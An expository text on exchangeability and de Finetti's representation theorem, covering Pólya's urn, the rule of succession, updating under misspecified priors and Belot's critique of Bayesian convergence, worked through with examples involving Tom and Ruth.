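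Because every number of whites is equally probable after n draws, that limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Tom's credence that it will be below 0.3 is 0.3, and his credence that it will be within 0.05 of 1/2 is only 0.1. His credence that it will be exactly 1/2 is 0, but so is his credence in every other exact value, because the distribution is continuous. With the three-ball urn, a credence of 0 did set 1/2 apart from other values.

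The long-run frequency varies less when the urn starts with more balls. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that if the urn begins with a white balls and b black ones, the long-run frequency of white has a beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. With one ball of each colour, this density is flat. With fifty of each, the probability of drawing white on a single trial is still 1/2, but the long-run frequency has a probability of about two thirds of being within five percentage points of 1/2.

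### What settles the limit

The urn's starting contents do not favour a limit of 0.8 over one of 0.3. The draws determine the limit, and the early ones have the most influence. *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* (2011) gives a formula for the probability that an urn with unequal numbers of the two colours will ever hold equal numbers. If the first ball drawn is white, leaving two white balls and one black, that probability is 1/2. If the first eight are all white, it is 1/256. Researchers in several fields have rediscovered this behaviour, which Pemantle notes is called "lock-in" in economics.

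A small change to the rule for adding balls removes this variation in long-run frequency. In an urn Bernard Friedman studied, each draw adds balls of both colours, but more of the colour drawn. Suppose Tom adds 1,000 balls of the colour he draws and one of the other. The proportion of white still tends to 1/2 with probability 1. When the urn is 90% white, the 1,001 balls added at the next draw include on average 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 900.1 white ones, which is slightly less than 90%. From any other proportion except 1/2, the average change is also slightly towards 1/2, and over enough draws these changes bring the proportion there.

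If Friedman's urn starts with equal numbers of the two colours, the single-trial probability of white and its limiting frequency are both 1/2, even though the draws are far from independent. Dependence between trials is therefore not enough to make the limiting frequency differ from the single-trial probability. Unlike draws from Pólya's urn, Friedman's draws are not exchangeable. Pemantle describes the exchangeability of Pólya's draws as apparently "a stroke of luck".

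Because Pólya's draws are exchangeable, a very different process can reproduce their probabilities. In this process, Ruth marks a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and hides it from Tom. She then throws darts at random at the line, calling out "white" if a dart lands left of the mark and "black" if it lands right of it. After n darts, the mark and the darts divide the line into n + 2 gaps. The next dart is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps, in the sense that all left-to-right orderings of the points are equally probable. If k darts landed left of the mark, k + 1 of the gaps are on that side. The probability that the next dart is white, given the colours so far, is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 2), as in Pólya's urn.

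Since the two processes agree at every step, they give every sequence of colours the same probability. In *Polya's Urn*, Wu uses a similar match, between the urn and a coin of unknown bias, to give a short proof that the limit is uniform. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) also includes the equivalence as a theorem. The position of the mark fixes the limiting frequency in the dart game before the first throw. Although nothing fixes it in advance in the urn, Tom could not tell the two processes apart from the colours alone, however many he heard.

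Draws without replacement can have the same probabilities too. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier studied such draws from an urn of unknown composition. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that if the urn holds n balls and all its compositions are equally probable, the n draws that empty it have the same probabilities as n throws in a process like the dart game. They therefore also match the first n draws from Pólya's urn, which gains a ball at every draw. With three balls, for example, the credence of 1/4 in two whites is divided equally among WWB, WBW and BWW, which gives each of them 1/12, as before.

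If Ruth's mark is at 0.8, the throws are i.i.d. with probability 0.8 of white. Because Pólya's urn matches the darts, its draws, including the first, are also i.i.d. with probability 0.8 of white, given that its limiting frequency will be 0.8. This can look like a contradiction, because the urn holds one ball of each colour at the first draw, so the chance of white is 1/2.

The two numbers are compatible because the limit depends partly on the first draw. Drawing white first makes a high limit more probable, so learning that the limit will be high would give Tom evidence that the first ball is white. Lewis's Principal Principle does not apply to someone with such inside information about the outcome. Before the first draw Tom has no such information, and his credence in white is 1/2. He can still treat that credence as the average of the possible limits, as he did when Ruth had fixed the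 composition in advance. De Finetti's theorem shows that the same is true of all exchangeable credences about an unlimited series of trials.

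## De Finetti's representation theorem

The theorem has two forms. The first covers a finite number of trials and can be proved by counting alone. The second covers an infinite sequence and follows from the first as the number of trials goes to infinity.

### A limited series works like emptying an urn

Suppose Tom has exchangeable credences about N trials, each of which will come out white or black. Given that exactly s trials come out white, he considers all sequences with s whites equally probable. He would assign the same probabilities to the sequences produced by randomly drawing every ball, without replacement, from an urn with s white balls and N − s black ones.

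Tom's credences are therefore those of someone who is about to draw every ball from one of N + 1 urns without knowing which urn it is. The urns contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N white balls, and the weight on each urn is Tom's credence in that number of whites. In the three-draw example, the four urns have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The actual trials could be tosses of a bent coin rather than draws from an urn.

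No other weights would give the same credences. Only the urn with s white balls can yield s whites, and it always does, so its weight must equal Tom's credence in s whites. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, describe the urns as the extreme points of the set of exchangeable assignments, so every exchangeable assignment is a mixture of the urns, but no urn is a mixture of other exchangeable assignments. For three trials, the set is a solid with four corners, one for each urn.

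### From a long series to an unlimited one

Tom will often want a credence about the first few trials only. Take a particular sequence of n results, of which k are white. If all N trials together will contain s whites, the probability that they begin with this sequence is

[s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1) × (N − s)(N − s − 1)…(N − s − n + k + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1)].

Ruth made this calculation for WWB when Tom was keeping the balls out. The numerator has k factors for the whites and n − k for the blacks, and the denominator has n factors. To get his credence in the sequence, Tom averages this probability over the possible values of s, weighted by his credence in each value.

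Removing a few balls makes less difference to a larger urn. If 70% of the balls are white and Tom returns none of the balls he draws, the probability of WWB is 0.175 with ten balls, 0.1494 with a hundred and 0.1472 with a thousand. If he returns each ball before drawing the next, it is 0.147.

Draws with and without replacement differ in probability only because a returned ball can be drawn again. Among n draws with replacement from N balls, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has probability 1/N of being the same ball. The probability of at least one repeat is therefore at most n(n − 1)/(2N), and returning the balls cannot change the probability of any result by more than this. For three draws from a thousand balls, the limit is 0.003. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) uses this bound in restating Heath and Sudderth's proof of the theorem.

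So if N is large, Tom can calculate almost as if he put each ball back after drawing it. The share of white in the whole series is F = s/N. His credence that the first n trials give a particular sequence with k whites is then close to the average of Fᵏ(1 − F)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, weighted by his credences in the possible values of F.

If the series has no end, and Tom's credences about all of it are exchangeable, he can make the error as small as he likes by choosing a large enough N. The possible values of F are 1/N apart, so they get closer together as N grows. In the limit, a distribution over all the numbers from 0 to 1 replaces the N + 1 weights, and an integral replaces the sum. McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* obtains this distribution from Helly's theorem, by which any sequence of distributions between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges to a distribution. Cifarelli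 and Regazzini attribute the urn argument to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932. De Finetti's first proof used Fourier methods, but he included Khinchin's argument in his 1937 exposition.

### The theorem for an unlimited series

Suppose that a person's credences about an unlimited series of white-or-black trials are exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, each sequence of n results with k whites has probability

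∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The person also gives probability 1 to the relative frequency of white tending to a limit, and μ is the person's probability distribution for that limit. For instance, if μ puts a weight of 0.3 on values of θ below 0.4, the person's credence that the limiting frequency will be below 0.4 is 0.3.

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the sequence when the trials are i.i.d. with probability θ of white. The integral averages it over the values of θ, with weights given by μ. If only a few values have any weight, the integral is an ordinary sum. For the two-composition urn it is

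1/2 × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1/2 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For Pólya's urn, μ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the integral equals k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, as before. A distribution can also combine a point mass with a continuous spread. Someone who thinks a coin is probably fair, but might be biased to any degree, could put a weight of 0.9 on θ = 1/2 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the whole range from 0 to 1.

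Conversely, every distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 gives a set of exchangeable credences, because a mixture of exchangeable assignments is exchangeable. Every such set for an unlimited series comes from exactly one distribution. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) credits de Finetti with this one-to-one correspondence. Statisticians usually start from a distribution over θ, which they call a prior. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, points out that the existence of a prior is a conclusion of de Finetti's theorem, not an assumption.

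The theorem extends to trials with more than two outcomes. For a die, θ becomes a list of six probabilities that add up to 1. De Finetti extended the result to numerical measurements in the 1930s, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved a much more general version in 1955. According to Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, a key idea in Hewitt and Savage's proof was that the i.i.d. assignments are the extreme points of the set of exchangeable ones. The i.i.d. assignments play the same role for an unlimited series as the N + 1 urns do for a series of N trials.

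### Why the frequency settles

In Pólya's urn, the frequency settles because the proportion of white balls has no tendency to rise or fall. A different argument, which uses only pairs of trials, works for all exchangeable credences.

As in the derivation of Bernoulli's law, the miss on a trial is its score (1 for white, 0 for black) minus the single-trial probability p. The expected square of the miss is the variance, σ² = p(1 − p). The expected product of the misses on two different trials is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the trials. Because the trials are exchangeable, σ² is the same for every trial and ρ is the same for every pair.

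Now compare the relative frequency after n trials with the relative frequency after a larger number, m. The expected squared gap between them is

(1/n − 1/m)σ²(1 − ρ).

To see why, we can write the gap as a sum of misses, each multiplied by a coefficient. The first n trials count towards both frequencies, so each has the coefficient 1/n − 1/m. The other m − n trials count only towards the second, so each has the coefficient −1/m. The coefficients add up to zero.

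Squaring the sum gives a square for each trial and a product for each pair of different trials. Let S be the sum of the squared coefficients. The squares then contribute σ²S to the expectation. Because the coefficients add up to zero, the square of their sum is zero too, so the products of different coefficients must add up to −S. The pairs therefore contribute −ρσ²S, and the total is σ²(1 − ρ)S. Finally,

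S = n(1/n − 1/m)² + (m − n)/m² = 1/n − 1/m.

For the two-composition urn, σ² is 0.25 and ρσ² is 0.16, so σ²(1 − ρ) is 0.09. The expected squared gap between the frequency after 10,000 draws and the frequency after any given larger number of draws is less than 0.09/10,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that these frequencies differ by 0.03 or more is below 1/100.

The calculation shows that the frequencies at different stages approach one another, but not that they approach p. Adding the same amount to every miss would leave the gap between two frequencies unchanged, since the coefficients add up to zero. After n trials, the expected squared difference between the frequency and p is ρσ² + σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If ρ is above 0, this never falls below ρσ². It tends to zero only when ρ is 0, as in Bernoulli's law.

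It remains to rule out a slow drift that never ends. We check the frequency after each square number of trials (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The expected squared gap between the frequencies at k² and (k + 1)² trials is less than 2σ²(1 − ρ)/k³. The expected gap is at most the square root of this, so it is below a fixed multiple of 1/k^1.5. These bounds have a finite sum over all k, so the sum of the gaps has a finite expectation and is therefore finite with probability 1. If the frequency at the checks swung forever between two values, that sum would be infinite, so the frequency at the checks must converge. Between one check and the next, the frequency can move by less than 2/(k + 1), which tends to zero, so the whole sequence of frequencies converges.

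This also completes the proof of the theorem. The weights on the N + 1 urns are the distribution of the frequency after N trials. Since that frequency converges, its distribution approaches the distribution of the limit, which is μ, so we don't need to pick out a subsequence.

The certainty that there is a limit is part of the person's credences. As Poirier puts it, the theorem commits researchers to believing in the limit in their "personal world", which the physical world might not match. The colours could come in blocks that keep doubling in length, so that the frequency never settles, even though Tom's exchangeable credences give such a series probability 0.

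The last steps of the proof assume that probabilities add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities. De Finetti required this only for finitely many, so he would not have taken those steps for granted. The law of large numbers that Cifarelli and Regazzini quote from him is about finite stretches of trials. For any small margin and any degree of confidence short of certainty, after enough trials the person will have at least that much confidence that the frequency will stay within the margin of its present value for the next k trials. The number of trials needed does not depend on k. Most mathematicians accept the stronger rule of addition, and with it the existence of a limit.

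### When a person can be certain of the limit

For a single white trial, the formula in the theorem reduces to ∫₀¹ θ dμ(θ). The single-trial probability is therefore the average of the possible limiting frequencies, as it was for each of the urns. For two whites the formula gives the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

variance of θ = P(two whites) − P(white)².

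If the trials are independent, P(two whites) equals P(white)², so the variance of μ is 0 and all its weight is on one value, which must be P(white). Conversely, if someone with exchangeable credences about an unlimited series is certain of a single limit, the mixture contains only one i.i.d. assignment, so they treat the trials as independent. If they don't treat the trials as independent, they must give some credence to limits above their single-trial probability and some to limits below it, because that probability is the average of the possible limits, weighted by credence.

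In each of the following cases, the single-trial probability is 1/2:

| Trials | P(two whites) | Variance of the limit | Standard deviation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Urn of 100 balls, each coloured by a coin toss | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Pólya's urn | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Two-composition urn | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Trickster's coin, with white for heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

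The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the limit typically lies from the single-trial probability. For the two-composition urn, the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

Even when trials are only slightly dependent, the long-run frequency can be quite uncertain. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if two draws are both white. Its fair price is 25 cents for independent draws and 25.25 cents for the urn of 100 balls, a difference of only a quarter of a cent. Yet Tom would be certain of a limit of exactly 0.5 with independent draws, while with the urn he should expect the limit to differ from 0.5 by about five percentage points.

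The variance does not show whether the single-trial probability is itself a possible limit. In Pólya's urn, the limit can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, including close to 1/2. An urn that is either about 79% or about 21% white, with credence 1/2 in each, has the same single-trial probability and variance, but its limit cannot be near 1/2. Tom has to consider more than two trials to tell such cases apart.

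### The moments of μ

The probability that the first k trials are all white is, by the formula, ∫₀¹ θᵏ dμ(θ). This average of θᵏ is called the kth moment of μ. It is 1/(k + 1) for Pólya's urn and (0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ)/2 for the two-composition urn.

Tom's credences in unbroken runs of white determine all his other credences. Two whites must be followed by either a white or a black, so

P(WWB) = P(WW) − P(WWW).

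For the two-composition urn, this is 0.41 − 0.365 = 0.045. Further subtractions give the probabilities of sequences with more blacks. Because the draws are exchangeable, the order of the colors doesn't affect a sequence's probability.

The moments also explain why μ is unique. Any distribution that represents Tom's credences must have the same moments, because each moment is one of those credences. Two different distributions between 0 and 1 cannot share all their moments, since polynomials in θ can approximate any continuous function on that range as closely as one likes. Alam (2019), in *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem*, remarks that uniqueness is clear once the theorem is written in terms of such averages.

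Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, bases the whole proof on moments. The kth moment of the relative frequency of white in N trials is the probability that k trials, picked at random from the N with repeats allowed, are all white. When N is large, the k trials are almost certainly all different, and exchangeability then makes the probability the same as for the first k. So as N grows, the kth moment tends to the probability that the first k trials are all white, and these probabilities, taken for every k, determine the distribution of the limiting frequency.

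Tom's credences about the three draws provide a test case. His credence in white on a single draw was 2/3, his credence in two whites was 1/2 and his credence in three was 0.4. Suppose μ has the density 2θ, which rises in a straight line from 0 at θ = 0 to 2 at θ = 1. Its kth moment is

∫₀¹ θᵏ × 2θ dθ = 2/(k + 2),

which is 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 for the first three values of k. The match is exact, so Tom can continue these credences to an unlimited series. He would have the same credences about a Pólya urn that started with two white balls and one black.

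But credences about three draws don't come close to determining μ. Consider an urn that is either 84.5% white, with credence 0.636, or 35.5% white, with credence 0.364. If Tom returns each ball, this urn gives the same credences about three draws, to three decimal places. The two distributions first differ at the fourth draw, and only slightly, with a ticket on four whites worth 33.3 cents under the first and 33 cents under the second. Their implications for the long run are very different. Tom's credence that the limit will be within five percentage points of 2/3 is about 13% under the first distribution and 0 under the second.

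### Two trials that must differ

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, gave the simplest example of how it can fail for a finite one. Suppose an urn contains one white ball and one black ball, and Tom draws both without replacement. Tom assigns probability 1/2 to each of the orders WB and BW, so his credences are exchangeable.

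If they were a mixture of i.i.d. assignments, the average of θ² would have to be 0, because two whites are impossible. All the weight of μ would then be on θ = 0. But two blacks are impossible too, so all the weight would also have to be on θ = 1, which is a contradiction. The variance of θ would also be 0 − 1/4, and a variance cannot be negative.

Kerns and Székely restore the formula by allowing negative weights. They begin with two draws with replacement from the same urn, which are i.i.d. with θ = 1/2. These draws produce two blacks with probability 1/4, one ball of each colour with probability 1/2 and two whites with probability 1/4. To leave only the mixed results, take this assignment twice over, then subtract half of the assignment that always produces black and half of the one that always produces white. The weights are −1/2 on θ = 0, 2 on θ = 1/2 and −1/2 on θ = 1. They add up to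 1 and give the right probabilities:

- WW: −1/2 × 0 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0
- WB: −1/2 × 0 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 0 = 1/2
- BW: −1/2 × 0 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 0 = 1/2
- BB: −1/2 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 0 = 0

Kerns and Székely prove that such weights exist for any exchangeable credences about a finite number of trials, whatever kind of outcomes the trials have. Dellacherie and Meyer had earlier sketched a proof for numerical outcomes but called the result "a luxury, which we shall not use". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023) report in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability* that de Finetti already knew that negative weights would make the representation work.

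However, μ no longer describes an opinion, because nobody can have a credence of −1/2 that the limiting frequency will be 1. In this example there is also no long run to have an opinion about, because the urn is empty after two draws.

### How far exchangeable credences can extend

Some exchangeable credences about n trials are extendable to a longer series and others are not. In 1969 de Finetti took up the question of how many further trials such credences could cover. The correlation between trials sets one limit. The expected square of the sum of the misses over N trials is

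Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which cannot be negative. So ρ must be at least −1/(N − 1). When two trials must differ, ρ is −1 and N can be no more than 2. For Ruth's draws without replacement from ten balls, ρ is −1/9, which allows exactly the ten draws that empty the urn. In an unlimited series ρ cannot be negative at all.

How confident Tom can be that two trials will differ depends on the length of the exchangeable series they belong to. If the series contains only those two trials, he can be certain. If it contains ten, his credence can be at most 5/9, which it reaches when he knows that exactly five will be white. The maximum is 50/99 for a series of a hundred and 1/2 for an unlimited series. Benavoli and colleagues apply a similar test to rolls of a die, to distinguish exchangeable credences that hold only for a few rolls from those that extend to an unlimited number.

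Exchangeable credences about two trials can be extended without limit if the correlation is zero or more, but this condition is not enough for three trials. Suppose Tom knows that the number of whites in three trials will be even, and his credence is 1/4 in each of BBB, WWB, WBW and BWW. These credences are exchangeable, and any two of the trials are independent. In an unlimited exchangeable series, P(two whites) = P(white)² would make all the trials independent, so his credence in three whites would be 1/8. It is 0, so his credences can't be extended without limit. The rule that credences about a pair of trials determine whether the limit is certain therefore holds only for an unlimited series.

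### Long series that come to an end

Nobody tosses a coin forever, so a theorem about unlimited series might seem to apply to nothing. Diaconis and Freedman answered this worry in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose a person's credences are exchangeable over N trials, each with two possible outcomes. Then some mixture of i.i.d. assignments gives every event in the first k trials almost the same probability as the person does, with an error of at most

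2k/N.

For the first 10 trials out of 1,000, the error is at most 0.02, even if the person's credences cannot be extended to a 1,001st trial. The earlier bound, based on the probability of drawing the same ball twice, gives 0.045. It grows with the square of the number of draws and is tighter only for fewer than five draws.

The mixing distribution in this result can refer to a finite series. Gavalakis and colleagues describe the distribution of the actual proportions of results in the whole series as the natural choice. For Tom, this distribution represents his credences about the share of white in all 1,000 trials. He can observe that share if he finishes the series, and until then he can treat the first ten trials as approximately i.i.d. given its value.

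The approximation is poor if k is a large part of N. When k reaches half of N, the bound is 1 and excludes nothing. Diaconis and Freedman also give examples showing that no bound that shrinks faster than k/N holds in general. If Ruth tells Tom that exactly 500 of the 1,000 results will be white, the first ten will look to him much like tosses of a fair coin, but once he has seen 999 results, he will know the last one for certain.

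## How predictions change as draws are observed

Tom's predictive probability is his credence that the next draw will be white, given the draws so far. If his credences are exchangeable, he can find it by dividing one probability he already has by another.

### The predictive formula

Suppose that t of the first n draws were white. The sequence Tom saw had probability P(t whites in n)/C(n, t). The same sequence with one more white at the end had probability P(t + 1 whites in n + 1)/C(n + 1, t + 1). To find his predictive probability, Tom divides the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one. Since C(n + 1, t + 1) is (n + 1)/(t + 1) times C(n, t), the result is

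If the draws are exchangeable and t of the first n were white, the probability that the next draw is white is (t + 1)/(n + 1) × P(t + 1 whites in n + 1) / P(t whites in n).

In the three-draw example, Tom's credence was 0.4 in three whites and 0.5 in whites on the first two draws. After two whites, his probability that the third draw will be white is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After one white and one black, in either order, it is 0.6.

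For large n, (t + 1)/(n + 1) is almost the same as t/n, the relative frequency so far. Tom's prediction is therefore close to the relative frequency if he had considered t + 1 whites in n + 1 draws about as probable as t whites in n. Fortini and Petrone call such predictive probabilities a learning rule because they describe how Tom learns about the next draw from earlier ones.

### Laplace's rule of succession

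If μ is uniform, as it is for Pólya's urn, P(t whites in n) is 1/(n + 1) and P(t + 1 whites in n + 1) is 1/(n + 2). The formula becomes

(t + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession. After six whites in eight draws it gives 7/10. For Jeffrey's thumbtack, with 6 ups in 20 tosses, it gives 7/22, or about 0.32, close to the 30% that Jeffrey thought reasonable.

Laplace himself applied the rule to the sunrise. He dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years earlier, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. The example drew much ridicule, although Laplace knew that the rule leaves out whatever else people know about the sun.

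The rule also prevents Tom from ever becoming confident in a general law about an unlimited series, such as that all future draws will be white. After n whites in n draws, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m draws will all be white, and this tends to 0 as m grows. The Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan worked out that after 100 confirming cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being the same. As Zabell describes, the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that the difficulty also arises in a finite series, when balls are drawn without replacement and all compositions of the urn are equally probable. After drawing ten whites from an urn of 1,000 balls, Tom would have a credence of only 11/1,001 that every ball is white.

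The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that this "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace one remedy to a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A uniform μ gives no weight to the single value θ = 1. Haldane gave it a weight of 1/2 and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 1. After ten whites in ten draws, the two distributions compare as follows:

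| Credence after ten whites in ten draws | Uniform μ | Haldane's μ |
|---|---|---|
| The next draw will be white | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| The next 11 draws will all be white | 0.5 | 0.958 |
| Every future draw will be white | 0 | 0.917 |

If the eleventh ball is black, θ = 1 is impossible, and someone who started with Haldane's μ follows Laplace's rule from then on.

### Updating on the two-composition urn

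A white ball is nine times as probable if the two-composition urn is 90% white as if it is 10% white. Each white that Tom draws therefore multiplies his odds on the 90% composition by nine, and each black divides them by nine. He started with odds of 1 to 1, so his odds are now 9ᵈ to 1, where d is the number of whites so far minus the number of blacks.

| d | Odds on the 90% composition | Credence in it | Predictive probability of white |
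|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | 0.899 |

When blacks are ahead by one, two or three, the predictive probabilities are 0.18, 0.110 and 0.101.

Tom's prediction depends on the draws only through d, so it is 0.890 both after two whites in two draws and after 501 whites in 1,000. Laplace's rule gives 0.75 and 0.501 respectively. To someone with a uniform μ, 501 whites in 1,000 are strong evidence of a limit near one half. Tom has ruled out such a limit, so he can only judge which of his two compositions makes the results less improbable.

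### Why today's prediction is the average of later ones

After one white, Tom's prediction is 0.82. If the next ball is white, it will rise to 0.890, and if the next ball is black, it will fall back to 0.5. He considers these outcomes 82% and 18% probable, so the average of his possible next predictions is

0.82 × 0.890 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82,

which is the prediction he has now.

This holds for all exchangeable credences. After seeing the first ball, Tom's credence that the third will be white is the average of the credences he might have after seeing the second, weighted by how probable he considers each. Because his credences are exchangeable, he considers the third ball as likely to be white as the second. His predictions for the next ball are therefore a martingale, like the proportion of white balls in Pólya's urn.

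The predictive probability also equals the expected limiting frequency, given the draws so far. After one white, Tom has a credence of 0.9 that his predictions will tend to 0.9 and a credence of 0.1 that they will tend to 0.1, so the weighted average is again 0.82. Before the first draw, he was already certain that his predictions would not tend to 0.5, but he could not use this to improve on 0.5 because he did not know which way they would move.

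### When μ excludes the actual frequency

Suppose Ruth has misled Tom, and six of the ten balls are white. After 100 draws there will be about 60 whites and 40 blacks, so d will be about 20 and Tom's odds on the 90% composition will be about 10¹⁹ to 1. His probability that the next ball is white approaches 0.9, even though only 60% of the balls he sees are white. He will keep paying up to 90 cents for tickets worth 60 cents on average.

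More draws will not correct him, because a value of θ with no weight never gains any. Conditioning shifts the weight to whichever of the available values fits the results best. *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models* (De Blasi and Walker, 2012) gives a general condition under which credence gathers around the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single draw, this is the average logarithm of the ratio of the result's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives it. With 60% white balls, the divergence is 0.31 for θ = 0.9 and 0.75 for θ = 0.1.

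The closest hypothesis in this sense need not be the numerically closest one. If Tom believed the urn was either 50% or 99% white, and it was really 80% white, his probability that the next ball is white would tend to 0.5. Although 99 is nearer to 80 than 50 is, a fifth of the balls drawn would be black, and the 99% hypothesis gives each black draw a probability of only 0.01.

Tom's predictions may also never settle. If white and black balls alternate, starting with white, d alternates between 1 and 0, so his probability that the next ball is white alternates between 0.82 and 0.5. The next ball is black whenever that probability is 0.82.

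Suppose that Ruth put in five balls of each colour, so that the draws are independent with probability 0.5 of white. At each draw, d is equally likely to go up or down by one. With probability 1 it returns to zero infinitely often, but it also spends longer and longer stretches far from zero. After 10,000 draws the share of white is probably within a percentage point of one half, but there is about a 98% chance that d is at least 4 or at most −4, which puts Tom's prediction within 0.0002 of 0.9 or 0.1. He will keep changing his mind about which composition the urn has, and will nearly always be almost certain of one of them. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) has a similar example, in which measurements average 0 but the person considers only averages of +1 and −1.

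Tom could notice that something is wrong, because before he began, his credence in exactly 60 whites in 100 draws was about one in 800 trillion. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* points out that a sensible statistician would check the model against the data and see how badly it fits, but that this check is "completely outside the formal apparatus of Bayesian inference". Tom would have to go back and choose a new μ.

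### Giving every interval some weight

He could have avoided the problem with a μ that gives positive weight to every interval between 0 and 1, however short. If 600 of 1,000 draws are white, the result is about six billion times as probable with θ = 0.6 as with θ = 0.7, and this factor grows exponentially with the number of draws. Almost all the weight eventually moves close to 0.6, however little μ puts there at first. The same is true of every sequence whose relative frequency tends to 0.6, whatever produced it.

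The person can start with a strong opinion, such as a weight of 0.9 on θ = 1/2 with the other 0.1 spread evenly. After 60 whites in 100 draws, their credence that θ is exactly 1/2 is 91%. After 600 whites in 1,000 draws, it is less than one in a million.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a result that David Freedman proved in 1963 for trials with finitely many possible outcomes. If there are chances, a person's credence will gather around the true one, with probability 1 according to that chance, if and only if μ gives positive weight to every region around it. When a trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, a person can give positive weight to every region and still become confident of a false hypothesis.

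### What "certain to converge" means

Before the first draw, Tom was certain that his predictions would converge to the limiting frequency. With five balls of each colour, they do not converge to it. His credences were still consistent, because he calculated his certainty, a credence of 1, from his own μ, which assigns probability 0 to the set of all sequences on which his predictions fail to do so.

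The general result behind this goes back to the mathematician Joseph Doob. In the version given by Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) in *Deceptive Credences*, a person's credence in a hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which that person assigns probability 0. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) remarks that this subjective certainty about convergence "is not as reassuring as one might wish".

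The relative frequency may also have no limit. If the colours alternate in blocks, each twice as long as the last, predictions by Laplace's rule never settle, because they follow the relative frequency. With the two-composition μ, Tom would swing between near-certainty of one composition and near-certainty of the other.

Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, argue that sequences whose relative frequencies diverge deserve to be taken seriously. They cite experiments in which relative frequencies failed to stabilise even over very long periods. No finite run of data can show whether a limit exists, so they treat convergence as an idealisation of roughly stable frequencies and divergence as an idealisation of unstable ones. They also point out that a set of sequences with probability 0 under one assignment may have positive probability under another.

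### Belot's charge of immodesty

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks this certainty of reaching the truth is a fault in the Bayesian account of rationality, on which credences obey the rules of probability and people update by conditioning. The account requires people to be as certain of success on problems where failure is normal as they are about a coin with a fixed bias. Belot accepts the certainty about the coin, because a μ that gives every interval of possible biases positive probability does lead to the truth in that case.

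Suppose a person sees the results of an endless series one at a time and wants to know whether the series is periodic, that is, whether it repeats some block forever. The person's credences need not be exchangeable. No finite run of results settles the question, since any run could be the start of either a periodic or a non-periodic series. An open-minded person should therefore always be ready to change their mind. Belot takes this to mean that, whatever they have seen, some further results would bring their credence in "periodic" to at least 1/2, and others would bring it below 1/2.

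This readiness makes an open-minded person vulnerable. Someone who knew their credences could show them results that bring the credence up to 1/2, then results that bring it back down, and repeat this forever, so that they never settle on an answer. Belot proves that, for such a person, sequences like this are typical in a topological sense. A property is typical in this sense if, when two players take turns adding any finite run of results to a sequence, the second can make sure that the sequence has the property, whatever the first does.

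The person nonetheless gives these sequences a total probability of 0. They cannot think their method is good but has some chance of failing in the long run. Belot calls this "a bizarre limitation".

The charge also applies to exchangeable credences. By adding enough whites on one turn and enough blacks on the next, the second player can keep the relative frequency swinging between 0.1 and 0.9. So sequences without a limiting frequency are typical too, yet Tom is certain that he will not see one. In another of Belot's examples, it snows on exactly those days when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. If white balls appeared by this rule, Tom would see black and white alternate, whether his μ was uniform or that of the two-composition urn.

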